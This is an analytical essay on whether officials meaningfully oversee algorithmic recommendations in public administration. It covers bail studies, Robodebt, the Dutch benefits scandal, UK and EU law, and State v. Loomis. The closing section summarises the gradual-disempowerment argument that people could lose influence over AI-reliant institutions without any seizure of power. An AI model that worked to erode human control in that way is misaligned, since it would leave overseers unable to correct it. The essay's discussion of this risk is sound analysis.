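Officials lose responsibility most easily when they confirm recommendations as a matter of routine. An official who accepts 60 recommendations a day without opening the files makes hardly any of those decisions herself, although the law treats all 60 as hers. English judges dealt with this problem long before the advice was automated. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, recalls a 1992 case about a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. An official may lawfully take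 advice, but she may not let the adviser dictate her decision.

Sometimes the official does check the recommendations but doesn't have time to reject all the wrong ones. The caseworker in the first section had time to reject at most seven of her 60 daily recommendations. If nine are wrong and she spots them all, she can only finish the day's work by signing two decisions she knows are wrong. A later inquiry will find her name on them, not that of the manager who set her workload. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that oversight rules often let agencies and suppliers shift the blame for a bad tool to frontline staff in this way.

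#### Advice as cover

Advice can also protect the official who makes the decision from blame. Albright studied this in Kentucky, where bail judges could already see each defendant's risk level when a reform in June 2011 added a recommendation not to require money bail if the risk was low or moderate. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so a judge who already used the risk levels learned nothing new about the defendant. If recommendations matter only as information, that judge's decisions shouldn't have changed.

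Lenient decisions in low-risk and moderate-risk cases rose by 50%. Part of that rise may have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels and now had to consider them. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, and she uses that estimate to separate out the 30 to 40% effect mentioned earlier. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who would have been obviously low risk to any judge, with only misdemeanour charges and no risk factors.

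Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge expects for a mistake. Let B be the blame she expects if a released defendant reoffends, and H the harm she sees in jailing him. She releases him if his risk is below H/B. With H = 1 and B = 5, her cut-off is 20%. If the recommendation shifts half the blame to whoever designed it, B falls to 2.5 and the cut-off rises to 40%. She would now release a man with a 30% risk, although her estimate of his risk has not changed.

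The results fit this explanation, but the study didn't measure blame. Judges may instead have read the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted. The Minneapolis Fed's version of Albright's abstract makes a weaker claim, that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

The cover that a recommendation provides can also encourage officials to be harsher. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The extra detentions may have protected the judges from criticism, but pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so they did little for public safety.

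When officials use an AI system's recommendation to deflect blame, nobody can be left responsible for the decision. A judge can say that she followed the recommendation, while the system's designer can say that she was free to ignore it.

#### Choices made before the case arrives

By the time an official reviews a recommendation, someone else has usually chosen its objective. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls it the "oversight fallacy" when accountability is attached to visible results while the important choices stay hidden in the design. He distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as failing to authorise a trade-off between efficiency and equity. An engineer who reviews a signal plan can catch a wrong traffic count but may not know that a supplier decided two years ago how much a bus passenger's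 time is worth, especially if the software runs on a closed platform like the one Vancouver has agreed to use.

Santoro goes too far when he includes Allegheny County's child welfare tool among systems that don't wait for human approval. Hotline workers there chose not to investigate about a third of the cases the tool labeled "mandatory". His description fits Tennessee's speed limit system much better.

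#### Losing the skill to disagree

Officials also need practice to disagree well with a system's advice. Sales warns of "judgmental atrophy", in which people who rely on a system gradually stop using their own judgement. Staff turnover could have the same result even if nobody's skills decline. If a fifth of an office leaves each year, regardless of experience, only a third of the staff from before the system arrived will remain after five years, and about a tenth after ten. Their replacements, like newer staff on Allegheny County's hotline, will never have decided a case without the system.

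There is little direct evidence on officials. Noti and Chen found that first estimates drifted within a single session, which is weak evidence of how an official's estimates would change over a ten-year career.

### What people decided in two scandals

People made the most damaging choices in both Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and neither was simply a case of officials accepting bad advice. Critics of government AI often cite the two cases. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in an opinion article against the United Arab Emirates' move towards agentic services, present them as examples of what happens when governments delegate decisions to algorithms.

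The Australian government used its Robodebt scheme to seek A$1.7 billion from 433,000 welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. The software took the income an employer had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the period the report covered. Suppose a woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. She then earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits.

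Ministers and senior officials chose to raise debts in this way, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law didn't support it. They also removed most of the manual checking and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. In many cases no official reviewed the calculation before the debt notice went out, so there was no recommendation for anyone to reject. A Royal Commission later found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". More careful caseworkers couldn't have fixed this, because the scheme itself was unlawful.

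In the Dutch case, officials played a much larger part than the risk model. The model selected applications for officials to check, and it discriminated by treating the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Other families came under suspicion because investigators targeted the childcare agency they used. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that a self-learning system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families in 2021, but that was the year the government resigned, and most of the harm had happened long before.

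Officials then decided whether to stop the payments and demand money back. They applied the law so strictly that a family that received €9,000 but couldn't prove it had paid €300 of its own share could have to repay all €9,000. The highest administrative court accepted this approach until 2019. Officials also refused many parents ordinary repayment plans because they classed them as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence. A fairer model would have changed which families officials checked, but families with a missing receipt would still have faced the same repayment rules.

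### UK law on decisions with a human in them

In the UK, a person's rights over a decision depend on whether a human took a meaningful part in making it. Article 22A, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added to UK data protection law, defines a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and as significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on someone.

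Article 22C applies to significant, solely automated decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that it entitles people to receive information about the decision, make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the law previously banned such decisions with narrow exceptions, and the reform permits them more widely, subject to safeguards.

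These safeguards don't cover decisions that officials make on software's advice. Suppose software refuses one woman's benefit claim on its own, while a caseworker refuses another's after reading a recommendation and checking the file for five minutes. The first woman has the Article 22C rights, but the second doesn't if those five minutes count as meaningful involvement, even if the recommendation determined the result. She may still be able to appeal or go to court, but a department can reduce its duties by adding a reviewer. Privacy International's complaint about the Home Office's immigration tool raises this problem.

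The Act sets no minimum review time or override rate for involvement to count as meaningful. Sales, writing about public law more generally, suggests that a department should be able to show that the official exercised real oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, updated its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), in March. A draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

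#### The duty to inquire

Huq argues that an older rule can protect people affected by decisions that fall outside Article 22C. The rule requires a decision-maker to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock set it out in the House of Lords in a 1976 dispute over grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools but had little time to select pupils for them. The education secretary thought this was unreasonable, partly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered the council to go ahead with an earlier plan for comprehensive schools. He lost the case. He hadn't found out whether the council could run an acceptable selection without the teachers.

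In Huq's view, an official who relies heavily on an advisory system should look into the system as well as the case. For example, a housing department that uses software to rank reports of damp should know whether anyone has tested it on homes like the city's own. The department needs to know more about the software the more it relies on the ranking.

However, the threshold for a court to intervene is high. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that public bodies mainly decide for themselves how much to investigate. A judge may step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. A tenant might therefore win if the housing department never tested its software, but would probably lose if it ran a small test two years ago, even though a new test would be sensible.

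Paul Craig, a leading writer on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for decisions in which AI plays a large part. Huq thinks courts can keep the standard and still demand more, because the more officials rely on AI, the more important information about its reliability becomes to a rational decision. His argument is a plausible development of the case law but not yet an established rule. It also leaves the tenant in the second example with little protection, and Craig's proposal would make the most difference there.

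Such a case would also be hard to prove. Sales notes that judicial review normally involves no cross-examination and no order to disclose documents, so courts rely on the public body's duty to explain the relevant facts candidly. He suggests that judges ask whether the official considered how the system performs in live use, whether its inputs have a justifiable link to the decision, and how much factors outside the model matter. A department that kept the kind of record described earlier for the damp reports could answer those questions. Even claimants who win usually get only a new decision, which may be no better for them, because the court reviews how the official made the decision and does not decide whether it was right.

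### EU law and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Public bodies could easily avoid the rule if an official's signature were enough for a decision to count as human.

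In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a company that supplies a score to deny responsibility for decisions based on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for the probability that someone will repay. A person who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and the agency replied that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, a rejected applicant might get no explanation from anyone, since the lender doesn't know how the agency calculated the score and the agency says it didn't make the decision.

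By the same reasoning, a recommendation to a public official could count as a decision even though she signs it. But the judgment concerned private lending, and the court didn't specify how strong the influence must be. A randomised trial like Dane County's could measure that influence, which an agreement rate can't. The judgment doesn't bind UK courts because it came after the UK left the EU.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of high-risk systems. Developers must make it possible for the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply to areas such as benefits, policing and migration in August 2026, but an amendment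 that entered into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Article 14 addresses an official's ability to disagree more directly than the logging duties do. But a developer can provide an override button without knowing whether officials will have time to use it. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard by itself. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study knew how accurate their systems were, and many still used them badly.

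### *State v. Loomis*

The best-known American ruling on a judge's use of a risk score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* (2016), written by Justice Ann Walsh Bradley. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied.

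Loomis's pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool designed for corrections departments. He scored high for all three kinds of risk it measured. The report also included a warning that the scores weren't intended to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge still cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation.

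Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He objected that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the method was a trade secret, that the score relied on data about groups rather than about him, and that it took gender into account. The court rejected his appeal, holding that judges may consider such a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, judges must also receive warnings that the method is proprietary, that nobody has validated it in Wisconsin, and that studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as high risk.

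The sentencing judge in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but he said this at a hearing about whether the sentence was lawful, and no one could test it. Sales explains that English courts are wary of reasons that a decision-maker first gives after a challenge. Abrahamson agreed with the majority in *Loomis* but added that a judge who considers such a tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. This requirement is useful, though a judge can still write sound reasons for a conclusion that a score first suggested.

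### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Green would want more than better reasons or clearer warnings. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that most of them rest on the untested assumption that people can do it. On his account, such a policy does harm if it leads an agency to adopt a flawed tool that it would otherwise have rejected. He sees *Loomis* as an example, because the court allowed a contested score partly because it believed judges could give it the right weight.

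He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it should show evidence that the oversight works. The public should be able to review the justification before the agency adopts the tool. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) similarly advises US states to ask whether to use AI before they ask how.

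One reply to Green is that people sometimes oversee software well, as child protection staff did in Allegheny County and Colorado. Green can accept both findings, because he objects to agencies assuming such results without testing for them. The Colorado trial is close to the kind of evidence he wants.

A stronger objection is that his test applies only to the software, not to the officials it would replace. If Senegal's tax administration had needed to justify the valuation formula but not its officials' judgement, any delay would have favoured the owners of expensive homes in Dakar, because officials undervalued those homes. An agency should have to compare the software and its officials with the same benchmark.

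Advance approval can also become a formality, as it did when the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for the new timetable. A required trial with results that outsiders can check would be harder to treat as a formality than a vote or a written justification. It would still hold someone responsible for choosing to adopt the tool, which a rule about individual reviewers does not.

### The case for discretion

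Even a well-tested system will be applied to some people it wasn't built for. Sales argues that officials should stay involved as "safety-valves" for such cases, particularly in welfare and housing. His other reasons for keeping officials involved apply even if the system is accurate. A hearing gives someone the experience of being listened to by another person, and a model that predicts the future from past behaviour may fail to respect a person's capacity to change.

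Removing discretion has harmed people. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh report that Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses' assessments of home care with algorithms, and that some people with cerebral palsy or quadriplegia had their care cut by 20 to 50%. Courts eventually stopped the states from using the systems.

The argument against discretion is that officials treat similar people differently, as they did with property owners in Dakar. Sales also recognises this problem, and notes that courts increasingly accept the benefits of consistent policies, provided officials can make exceptions.

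How wide those exceptions should be depends partly on how many errors officials correct and how many they introduce. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 cases involve an important fact that is missing from the file, and that the system gets these 50 wrong and the other 950 right. Officials who can override it freely correct 40 of the 50 but introduce errors in 60 of the others, so total errors rise from 50 to 70. If they may override only for a new fact that they can name, they might correct 30 and introduce 5, leaving 25 errors. The distinction mattered in Sweden, where caseworkers' overrides for job offers turned out well but those for reluctant jobseekers did not.

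A narrow rule like this makes sense when the legislature has settled the objective, but not when the official has to weigh competing aims. Her disagreement with the recommendation may then be about values, and she may have no new fact to name. If a hearing is also meant to respect people's dignity, counting errors won't measure its full value.

### Influence that moves without a vote

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument, starting from the observation that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. Competition gives institutions a reason to replace people with AI wherever it is cheaper or better. As institutions come to need people less, people lose influence over them, even if every election and public office continues as before. This can happen without an AI system seizing power or a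 legislature transferring it.

A ministry could start by using an AI assistant to summarise evidence. Later the assistant might also draft the options, recommend one, write the reasons and assess the results, with the minister still signing each decision. Each step could be sensible by itself, and voters would have no single change to oppose.

So far, there is only limited evidence that officials simply defer to advisory systems. Caseworkers in Sweden and traffic engineers in Boston rejected or reversed much of the advice they received. But they had good reasons to resist many of these recommendations, and refusing will be harder to justify if future systems are usually right. Officials who stop refusing advice may also stop checking it. Most decisions could then improve while the government loses the ability to notice when the system's objective is wrong.

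Another reply is that control never depended on one person's judgement. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, argues that there is no simple way to monitor whether a leader uses AI well, and that what matters is a network of institutions able to hold her to account. A court or an opposition party can challenge a minister's decision however she reached it. This is a good answer as long as those institutions judge independently, but if auditors, journalists and opposition researchers all rely on the same few models as the ministry, they may miss the same mistakes.

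A public body could test whether its staff are becoming dependent on the system by hiding its advice each year in a random 5% of low-risk cases whose right answers it can later check. Suppose officials are right in 93% of cases with advice in both the first and fifth years, but their accuracy without it falls from 79% to 65%. The published results would not show this decline. If accuracy without advice stayed at 79%, the office would have good evidence that its staff could still work without the system.
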